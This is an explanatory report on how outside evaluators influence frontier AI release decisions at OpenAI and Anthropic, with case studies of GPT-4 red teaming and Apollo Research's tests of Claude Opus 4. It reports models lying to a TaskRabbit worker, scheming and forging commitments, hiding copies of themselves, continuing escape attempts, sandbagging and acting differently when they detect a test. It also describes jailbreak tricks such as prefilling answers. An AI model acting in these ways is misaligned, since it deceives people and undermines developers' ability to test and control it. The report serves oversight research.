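# How outside evaluators influence frontier AI release decisions

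## Who outside evaluators are and who decides on a release

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they offer a new model to customers, their staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether it could act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. OpenAI began letting outsiders do part of this testing for GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. An outside evaluator is a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Governments have evaluators too, chiefly the UK AI Security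 Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Outside evaluators produce evidence, but the developer's executives decide whether to release a model to customers or the public, and with what limits, delay or safeguards. Whether the evidence changes that decision depends a good deal on procedure, such as when it arrives, who reads it and whether anyone has to respond to it.

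Most third-party assessments rely on public information and products already released, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). These assessments can embarrass a company into fixing a problem, but they come too late to affect the release decision. To see an unreleased model, an evaluator normally needs an agreement with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluation. An outsider who works under such an agreement, paid or unpaid, is a contracted evaluator.

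### From checkpoint to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the more explicit sequence of steps in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). This is a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

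When a release candidate is ready, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a variant that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for "deep dives". Outside testers formally enter at this stage, because OpenAI lists third-party evaluations among the deep dives, along with laboratory studies and attacks on the model by human experts.

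In practice, outside evaluators often start before the model is finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside groups early checkpoints before deployment. This gives evaluators more time, but the developer may continue training the model, so the results may not apply to the version customers get.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, what measures guard against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

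At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership may decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports. The board may reverse a decision, but its consent isn't required beforehand. Employees have a channel for reporting that the company is breaking the framework, but the framework's governance rules contain no matching channel for outside evaluators to raise a concern above the CEO.

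OpenAI has since divided the process into more stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sealed-off research to internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI writes that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment, so "may" could signal a looser rule or could be loose wording in a blog post.

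### Anthropic's rules after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and had amended it four times by the summer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Before the rewrite, the company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so an evaluator who showed that a model had crossed a threshold could hold Anthropic to that promise. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises delay in a few situations, for instance when it has a clear lead over its competitors with a model that could automate AI research but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

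The central document is now the risk report, a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, with the evidence for it. Anthropic's own specialists draft it and colleagues criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who answers for the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment that depend on it. Afterwards they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company who elect part of its board. Board and Trust normally receive notice and do not vote. They must both approve only where the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway. (OpenAI has a competitor clause of its own: if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker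 safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and that it stays more protective than the rival.)

Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports mostly read about models that customers already use. The company publishes a report every three to six months, rather than with each model, and the report covers the models that are already public on a given date. If a new model is significantly more capable than any the company has analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis for it. Other models launched between reports come with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving the relevant deployment decisions.

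Anthropic must commission a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February text by a research institute on AI policy, calls the first condition "a very high bar". Under an amendment that Anthropic (2026) dates to 29 April, the Trust can also demand a review and must approve the reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of its submission to the board and has 30 days to comment publicly. A critical review can therefore appear weeks after the CEO has signed, though Anthropic says it would like reviews eventually to be complete before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

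### How the two companies word outside input

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to its rules to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for who decides on a deployment. OpenAI commits in the new framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the company judges what is acceptable. The phrases below determine an outside evaluator's place in the process.

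| Occasion | Wording | Who decides whether it happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: independent tests of dangerous capabilities | "when available and feasible" | OpenAI, if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing |
| OpenAI: outside attacks on the safeguards | "if high quality third-party testing is available" | OpenAI, on the same terms |
| OpenAI: expert opinion on the evidence | the advisory group "may opt to get" it | The advisory group |
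| OpenAI: experts' advice on accepting the remaining risk | "as available and appropriate" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: outside tests for a risk report | "as appropriate" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: comments on a draft risk report | Anthropic will "usually" seek them | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: full external review | Anthropic "will complete" one | Automatic if Anthropic finds that both conditions hold; otherwise the Trust can ask |

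There is a decent argument for this vagueness, since few organisations can do the testing and a strict requirement would let one evaluator's backlog delay a launch for reasons unrelated to safety. But it also means that either company can usually skip an outside test, or run one and disregard the result, without breaking its own rules. Anthropic's one regular commitment is a third-party check about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures and does not assess the substance of its decisions.

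### Positions an outsider can hold

Before a release, outside evaluators most often test the model through an interface. The developer gives them access to the unreleased model, and they run their own tasks on it. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and METR's measurement of how long a task the model could complete.

Subject experts contribute knowledge of their field rather than a set of tests. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on the models and scored how much the answers would help a novice. Methods reviewers read the developer's experimental design and results and recommend changes, but run no experiments themselves. OpenAI uses such reviewers because some experiments need infrastructure that few organizations outside the large developers have. Reviewers of a risk report judge whether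 the evidence supports the company's overall argument.

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside the developer's offices or systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for this role. Goodfire specialises in reading the internal workings of models.

Government testers can bring knowledge that private groups may not lawfully hold. OpenAI concedes, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. While it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. Sometimes one organisation lends a researcher to another. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff investigated, joined by a researcher from a different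 nonprofit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### What an evaluator can see

The usual terms for access to a model come from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer would. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), observe the internal activity they produce, and retrain a copy. Grey-box access is anything in between, and people define its limits differently. It may mean seeing the chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or being allowed to fine-tune the model without seeing the weights.

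The difference matters most when a test finds nothing. If a black-box tester gets a model to do something dangerous, the model has that ability. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, the tester may have chosen poor prompts, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them. It also gave several evaluators the chain of thought because, it said, some sandbagging might be visible only there.

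The type of access an evaluator has doesn't determine which version of the model they test. Even through an ordinary black-box interface, they may be testing a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer any request. Testing this version shows a lot about raw capability but nothing about whether the safeguards hold. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the product customers will use.

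Evaluators need documents and conversations with staff to learn whether a company's monitoring works in its own offices, or whether staff argued against a launch. Access to the model, however deep, won't reveal either. Brundage and colleagues ask for training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor must take on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Employee-level access, roughly what an employee doing similar risk work would have, would provide much of this evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers its embedded evaluators checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with its researchers, "based on what each evaluation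 needs". Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI can choose which staff the evaluators talk to.

### Four grades of influence

An outside evaluator's effect on a release falls into one of four grades.

1. **No recorded effect.** The evaluator did the work, and nobody has documented a resulting change to the model, its safeguards or the launch.
2. **A safeguard or the model changed.** The developer retrained the model, added a filter or tightened its monitoring because of what the evaluator found.
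3. **The developer delayed or narrowed the release.** Customers got the model later, or fewer of them got it, or it came without some of its features.
4. **The outsider could block it.** The evaluator held a power to stop the release, whether from a contract, a law or the company's own rules.

The top grade differs from the others because it measures a power the evaluator holds rather than events. An evaluator who has a veto but never uses it still gets the top grade, since the developer has to plan around the veto. In the texts above, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an outside evaluator a veto. Outside evidence can at most persuade the CEO, or perhaps a board.

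Improving a test does not by itself count as influence on a release. OpenAI reports that outside reviewers' recommendations changed how it ran its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. The changes improved the evidence, but they would have reached the second grade only if that evidence had changed the model, a safeguard or the launch.

### The unseen alternative

An evaluator changed a release if it would have gone differently without the evaluator. Only the developer is in a position to know that, and even its own staff may not be sure. If an outside group reports a flaw in a safeguard and the company fixes it before launch, the company's own testers, who were working on the same model in the same weeks, may have found the flaw first. If the company postpones the launch, the reason may be the outside report, an internal warning, a shortage of computing power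 or a competitor's schedule.

Companies keep most of the records that could settle such questions internal. OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Anthropic shows the complete risk report to at least 200 of its employees. The public sees only what the company chooses to publish, and the company has an incentive to credit outsiders because doing so makes a launch look more trustworthy. Evaluators aren't neutral about their own importance either. OpenAI promises in its 2025 post to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", but its examples are of improved methods and additional evidence. It names no launch that it postponed or limited because of those assessments.

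The record can also understate influence. A developer that expects outsiders to test a safeguard may fix it before they start. The evaluators then find nothing wrong, and the case gets the lowest grade even though the developer made the fix because it expected the test. The lowest grade is therefore called "no recorded effect" rather than "no effect".

A finding dated before a release decision is some evidence that an evaluation influenced it. The evidence is stronger if the change closely matches a specific recommendation, or if an earlier launch plan survives for comparison. An admission against the speaker's own interest is stronger still. Without any of these, an outsider has only the order of events, which can fit many explanations. For example, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, and in August it slowed its work on Astra because of the model's cyber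 capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the two events together, but acknowledges that the sequence doesn't prove a connection and that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

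## GPT-4: the first outside testers at OpenAI, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, seven months before it launched the model. It engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI asked them to "red team" the model, which means attacking it as an adversary would and reporting what goes wrong. It chose people with earlier research or experience in a risk area, and acknowledged that this favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking countries. It also thought its method probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already considering.

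The outside experts tested early versions of the model, including one with minimal safeguards that OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, and later versions whose safeguards were still in development. Customers received GPT-4-launch. In the system card, OpenAI gives a date for only one adversarial test of GPT-4-launch, which it ran itself on 10 March 2023, a few days before release.

Weapons specialists found that GPT-4 could in some cases save a would-be attacker several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. Another tester connected the model to a literature search, a chemical database and a tool for checking suppliers, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug, which served as a harmless stand-in for a more dangerous compound. The tester then ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's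 home.

OpenAI reports that it added prompts written by the testers to the data it used to train refusals, and that their work helped it decide which automatic tests to build and which safeguards worked best. By this account, the red team as a whole reached the second grade of influence, a changed model. The evidence is only moderately good, because it comes from the developer and doesn't trace any change to a particular tester.

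OpenAI also asked a group of expert forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, though it gave the same concern as one reason for the six months it had already spent on safety work. It doesn't report when it received the forecasts or what launch date it then planned, so there is no record that the forecasts affected its decision.

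### The Alignment Research Center's tests

One of the outside groups was a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studied how to keep advanced AI acting as people intend. Beth Barnes, who led the team, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, she said that someone should check whether a potentially dangerous system is safe before anyone builds it, and certainly before it gets access to the internet. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI says it gave the team early access as part of the red teaming, but doesn't explain how it came to invite ARC.

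ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep running and spread without human help. The team ran the model in a simple program that let it execute code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then investigated whether, given a rented server, a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, this program could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They also tested it on smaller tasks this could involve, such as sending a deceptive email to a chosen person, installing an open-source model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

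In one well-known task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The episode shows that the model would lie to get a task done, but not that it could plan and complete a whole escape on its own. OpenAI also warns that it picked the examples in the card to illustrate particular concerns.

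ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. But the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for these tasks), which might have improved its performance. It also did not have the final version, which handled longer texts and solved problems better, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about GPT-4-launch. In that statement, published with the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it was releasing the model before the outside test of this danger was finished. In the card's overview, OpenAI described the result more loosely, concluding that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of replicating itself. Someone who read only the overview could easily think this conclusion was about the released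 model.

OpenAI describes no role for ARC in the decision to launch. In the acknowledgements, it states that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. This disclaimer protected the testers from appearing to approve the launch, and it is consistent with nobody having asked for their approval. Barnes (2024), in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, wrote that nobody should consider her group to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. She described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

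ARC's tests therefore get the lowest grade, "no recorded effect". The team isn't known to have objected to the launch, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated an objection.

Barnes's team announced on 19 September 2023 that it was leaving ARC to become a separate organisation, and on 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its early work gave it a reputation for being close to the companies. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access in the year since.

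### Nathan Labenz's account

A few testers spoke publicly after GPT-4's release. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the red team, told the Financial Times (2023) in April that OpenAI's new ChatGPT plug-ins, which let the chatbot use other companies' services, risked leaving humans "out of the loop". Nathan Labenz also described his testing publicly, but he withheld one part of his account until November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

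Labenz led AI research at Waymark, a small company whose software makes video advertisements. In a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, rebroadcast with a new interview, he recounted that OpenAI had few large customers in 2022 and gave Waymark a preview of GPT-4 because the company had a record of useful feedback. An OpenAI employee interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. Labenz already preferred GPT-4 to going to the doctor, and he thought the question showed that OpenAI's staff had underestimated what they had built. He said he wanted to join a safety review if they had one, and they invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

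He dropped his other work for the two-month project and found the red team small and not very active. Few of the testers seemed to know how to get good results from a language model, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. For a while he wrote about half the posts in the channel. OpenAI told the testers not to run benchmarks, so he typed benchmark questions one at a time to see how the model compared with others.

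The model's behaviour also worried Labenz. The first version would help with anything. When he played an anti-AI radical and pushed it over several turns, it proposed assassinations and named possible targets. OpenAI later supplied a "Safety" edition, which the company expected to refuse every unsafe category of request. This version refused a blunt question about killing as many people as possible, but complied if Labenz wrote the first few words of a willing answer. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't reproduce it.

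Labenz still thought GPT-4 was probably safe to release, because it wasn't capable enough to help with a catastrophe. He was afraid of the next model, since OpenAI's control over its models didn't seem to be keeping up with their power. He asked what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before launch and whether there was a plan for its successors. The staff assured him they had a plan but said they could not share it.

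Labenz told them he felt obliged to take the matter to someone else. They didn't forbid it, but they didn't suggest anyone. He consulted several people he knew in the field, who had heard at most rumours of the model. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board and put him in touch with a member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but hadn't used it. As Labenz remembers it, the member said, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." Labenz urged the member to try the model and investigate the gap between its capabilities and OpenAI's control over it. The member thanked him and agreed to look into it.

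Soon afterwards, the staff running the red team called him into a video meeting. They said they had heard he was talking to people, told him this was inappropriate and removed him from the programme. He later worked out that another tester had reported him, apparently for fear that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that the team had said he was guilty of "indiscretions", and that the matter would continue internally without him.

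### How much of this others confirm

OpenAI's disclosures give good support to the technical part of Labenz's account. The company names him among its testers and prints an answer in which GPT-4-early begins to discuss how to kill the most people with one dollar. It also admits that some ways of bypassing the safeguards still worked on the launch version.

Labenz is the only source for the board meeting, his removal and the message about "indiscretions". He names nobody else involved, and he concedes that his memory of the board member's words may have changed through repeated recall. OpenAI does not appear to have answered his account publicly. He is also not entirely consistent about who on the board had not tried GPT-4 before its early release. In the subtitle of his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he says "the board" had not, but in the podcast he speaks only of the member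 he met.

Other evidence makes it more plausible that a board member was poorly informed. Helen Toner, then a director, said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Neither report is evidence about what happened to Labenz.

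Labenz came to see OpenAI more favourably. When the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, he found that its safeguards held up far better against his old prompts than the Safety edition's had. He concluded that he had seen only a small part of OpenAI's work, at a very early stage. This weakens his original suspicion that the company was being negligent, but it has less bearing on how OpenAI handled his complaint.

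### No recognised route past the team

According to Labenz, the team that invited him also received his complaints about its programme and could remove him from it. When he bypassed the team and went to the board member, the board member asked the same team to assess him.

OpenAI had a defensible reason to remove him. He had discussed an unannounced model with people outside the company, and a developer that cannot trust testers to keep its secrets will probably admit fewer of them. But he had first raised his concerns with the staff and warned them that he would go further. If they had referred him to a senior person authorized to hear his concerns, he would have had much less need to consult friends. OpenAI's 2025 framework still had no reporting channel for outside evaluators, and formal routes for them to report concerns are still mostly proposals.

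Labenz had become a tester through his company Waymark's relationship with OpenAI, which also featured Waymark on its website. He said in an episode of his podcast, rebroadcast by 80,000 Hours, that he hadn't wanted to damage that relationship by disclosing a weakness in GPT-4 that he had reported during the red teaming. He privately advised OpenAI to tell its testers more, warning that the secrecy could radicalise some of them. The staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. This may have improved later testing, but that wouldn't count as an effect on GPT-4's release.

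Labenz's prompts may have been among those OpenAI used in training, in which case he shares in the red team's second grade. His warning to the board had no recorded effect on the launch, and a weakness he had kept quiet about remained afterward. He had told GPT-4 to play a criminal who tricks a user into revealing their mother's maiden name, and had explicitly warned it that it could go to jail if caught. He submitted the example in the format OpenAI requested and retested it on each new version. The launch version still followed the prompt, as did the June 2023 update. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, refused the original prompt but complied when he removed the references to crime.

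## Claude Opus 4: an evaluator advises against deployment

Labenz had to publicise his own warning about GPT-4, but two years after that launch, Anthropic itself published an outside evaluator's objection. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and its *System Card* (2025) included advice from Apollo Research against deploying an early version. Customers already had the model by the time the public could read this advice. Axios covered it the next day in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Fortune (2025) followed a day later and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing similar cards late or not at all.

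### What Apollo tested

Anthropic contracted Apollo to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo received an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. The simulated files in one of Apollo's test transcripts are dated late April 2025. Apollo generates such dates to look believable to the model, so it probably ran the tests three or four weeks before the launch, though the dates don't prove it.

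Apollo Research tested for scheming, which it defines as a model covertly pursuing a goal its developer or user would not want. Its tests give the model a goal, some tools and files in a fictional organisation. The files contain evidence of a conflict, such as a plan to replace the model, and Apollo counts how often the model responds with deception or sabotage. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, which Apollo published after the release, describes how strongly the instructions emphasised the goal. Apollo either told the model that nothing mattered except its goal (a "strong goal nudge") or simply gave it the goal ("no nudge"). In one test Apollo gave the model no goal, so any scheming had to come from a tendency the model had acquired in training.

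Apollo Research told Anthropic that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied. The checkpoint was also more proactive about it, and sometimes stuck to a lie under questioning. Apollo's summary in the card gives no percentages for these comparisons. Its later post says that scheming was far more common than in earlier models across all the tests with a strong nudge, and also occurred in almost every test without the nudge.

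In the most extreme transcript, the model worked for a made-up farming company and tried to keep the company committed to an animal-welfare strategy after the model was replaced. It wrote a "legally binding" commitment with fake signatures from regulators and shareholders and $5 billion in penalties for backing out. It also hid copies of itself and wrote a script to restore its files if they disappeared. It misconfigured part of the scheme, and Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in this toy setting.

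Apollo did not think the checkpoint could cause a catastrophe by scheming, and found it worse at sabotaging other AI systems than two earlier Claude models were. But the checkpoint deceived so often when deception would help it that Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

### Anthropic's explanation and fixes

Anthropic accepted most of this. Its staff had seen similar behaviour in the same checkpoint and called the increase over the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning". They blamed the behaviour mainly on the checkpoint following harmful system prompts far too readily. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business customer can write for a model. When Anthropic told an early version to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic also pointed out that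 Apollo's scenarios were artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co.", and that most of them included an instruction to pursue a goal no matter what.

While investigating, the staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, but didn't think the omission was the sole cause, so they made several other changes to the training. They reported that the model then complied with such prompts only very rarely. For example, early versions had complied almost every time they were asked to promote sham medical products to users of an advice app. The final model complied far less often, at the same rate as earlier Claude models.

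Anthropic had no results from Apollo's own tests on the final model when it published the card. It relied on its automated audit, in which one AI system tries out scenarios on another, and concluded that the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, praised the card overall but called it "a strange choice" to get such advice from Apollo and then not hire it again for the final tests.

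Apollo Research later ran its tests on the released model, and the results only partly support Anthropic. Without the nudge, scheming had roughly halved, a statistically significant drop, but the rate was still higher than for any of the Sonnet models. With the strong nudge, there was no significant change overall, as the model improved on four tasks and got worse on three.

This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If too much obedience to prompts had caused most of the scheming, the fix should have helped most where the prompts were most forceful. Anthropic could reply that it had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, while Apollo's forceful prompts gave it harmless goals, such as promoting renewable energy. That may be right, but nobody could examine the discrepancy before the launch because the comparison didn't exist yet. Testing only an early version also means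 that a glaring flaw can hide subtler ones, and the outside evaluator can't test again after the developer fixes it.

### Who judged the problem solved

Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer formally decided which safeguards Opus 4 needed. They applied thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. No threshold covered a high rate of scheming, so Apollo's finding did not trigger any rule. Anthropic lists third-party assessments among the evidence for the decision, but does not name Apollo there.

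Anthropic concluded that the model no longer schemed unusually often after a separate alignment assessment, its first broad one. It judged the final model about as likely to misbehave as its predecessors, but more capable and therefore possibly somewhat riskier. Anthropic's staff had trained the model and diagnosed and repaired the fault, and they also decided that the repair was good enough.

Apollo Research was not well placed to make that judgement either. It writes that it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint, what mitigations the company had applied or planned, or which of Anthropic's safety levels the model would fall under. Apollo is still unsure whether its advice was too cautious. It now describes the advice as a "soft recommendation" not to deploy the checkpoint before further investigation and safety training, but the original sentence contained no such condition.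 Apollo has since drafted a replacement, in which it warns that everyday users would probably encounter some deception and asks the developer to find the cause and do more safety training before using the model internally or externally. This would have been more useful to Anthropic, because the company would have known what had to happen before Apollo dropped its objection.

Anthropic also lacked information, because Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. Anthropic (2025) disclosed this in a later risk report on Opus 4, which METR reviewed. Evaluators have a good reason to withhold such details, because a developer that has the tests could train a model to pass them. But withholding them also makes it harder for the developer to repeat the tests on a repaired model.

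### Whether the advice stopped anything

Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying one version of the model, and Anthropic released a different version that schemed less, at least when it wasn't nudged. The risk report gives some support to the view that Apollo stopped the release of a dangerous model. In it, Anthropic says its alignment evaluations influenced training "at a high level", including how much the training emphasised sensitivity to system prompts, the flaw it considered mainly responsible for Apollo's results. However, the passage is about alignment evaluations in general and doesn't single out Apollo's.

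Anthropic would probably have replaced this checkpoint anyway. Its own staff had seen the problem, and it is hard to imagine the company knowingly selling a model that tried to buy nuclear material when asked. They also still had time to train it further. Anthropic therefore gave up little by following the advice, and the case doesn't show what the company would do if an evaluator objected to a version it was ready to sell.

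According to the same card, Anthropic found that Opus 4 would usually continue an escape from the company's servers if it believed it had already begun one. Staff added targeted fixes only "very late in training", and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic released it anyway, arguing that its security was good enough to prevent an escape and that the model rarely began one. That reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic could have made a similar argument for going ahead if Apollo had found its problem in the release candidate a week before the launch.

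Internal records could settle most of this. The best evidence would be a launch plan from April 2025 showing whether anyone had proposed releasing this checkpoint, and whether the launch date moved after Apollo reported. It would also help to know when Anthropic's staff noticed the missing dataset. If they noticed before hearing from Apollo, Apollo's findings can't have led them to it. A change that addressed something only Apollo had found would be good evidence of influence. Anthropic may have made one, since it concedes that harmful system prompts don't explain all the results.

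The effect of Apollo's advice against internal deployment could be tested separately. Anthropic mentions pilot use of the model inside and outside the company but doesn't identify the versions involved in its summary of the findings. If employees had this checkpoint and lost access after Apollo reported, the advice had an effect, regardless of Anthropic's launch plans. If they kept using it, Anthropic disregarded that part of the advice.

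For now the case gets the lowest grade, "no recorded effect". Apollo's findings may well have helped change the model, which would earn the second grade, but Anthropic doesn't credit them with any particular change. Apollo's request for more safety training closely matches what Anthropic did, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Apollo published the request only after the release.

### Apollo's later tests of Claude

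Models soon became better at recognising Apollo's tests. When Apollo published its comparison of the two Opus 4 versions, a superficial check found that the models examined recognised the test in their reasoning and acted on it in fewer than 1% of test runs. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its contributions to system cards, gives Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, as the next Claude model it tested. Apollo found that a checkpoint of this model deliberately underperformed and had strong "evaluation awareness", meaning that it could tell a test from ordinary use.

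Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Preliminary tests revealed no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo thought that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and these would take a long time to develop. It also co-wrote the card's statement about its testing, which warns readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

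If a model detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo and OpenAI had measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. When they removed the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

An evaluator can still report its findings when a model shows evaluation awareness. Apollo had done so for Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it did so for Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. The UK AISI had three working days with an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. It reported finding no instances of the model sabotaging safety research, and listed evaluation awareness among the limitations of that result. Apollo based its refusal on what it thought it could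 responsibly claim in the time it had.

### What "no conclusion" does to a release

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint. There is no record that the missing assessment led Anthropic to delay the launch or add a safeguard. According to the card, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer again chose the safety level and did not need a finding from Apollo to do so.

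When an evaluator advises against deployment, the developer at least has an objection to answer. If the evaluator reaches no conclusion, the developer can go ahead much as it would after a clean result, which creates a bad incentive. As models get better at recognizing tests, outside evaluators can support fewer objections, even if the models are no safer. The developer also normally decides how long the evaluators have, and a short window makes an inconclusive result more likely. This can happen without bad faith, and Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in working with Apollo and others on the problem.

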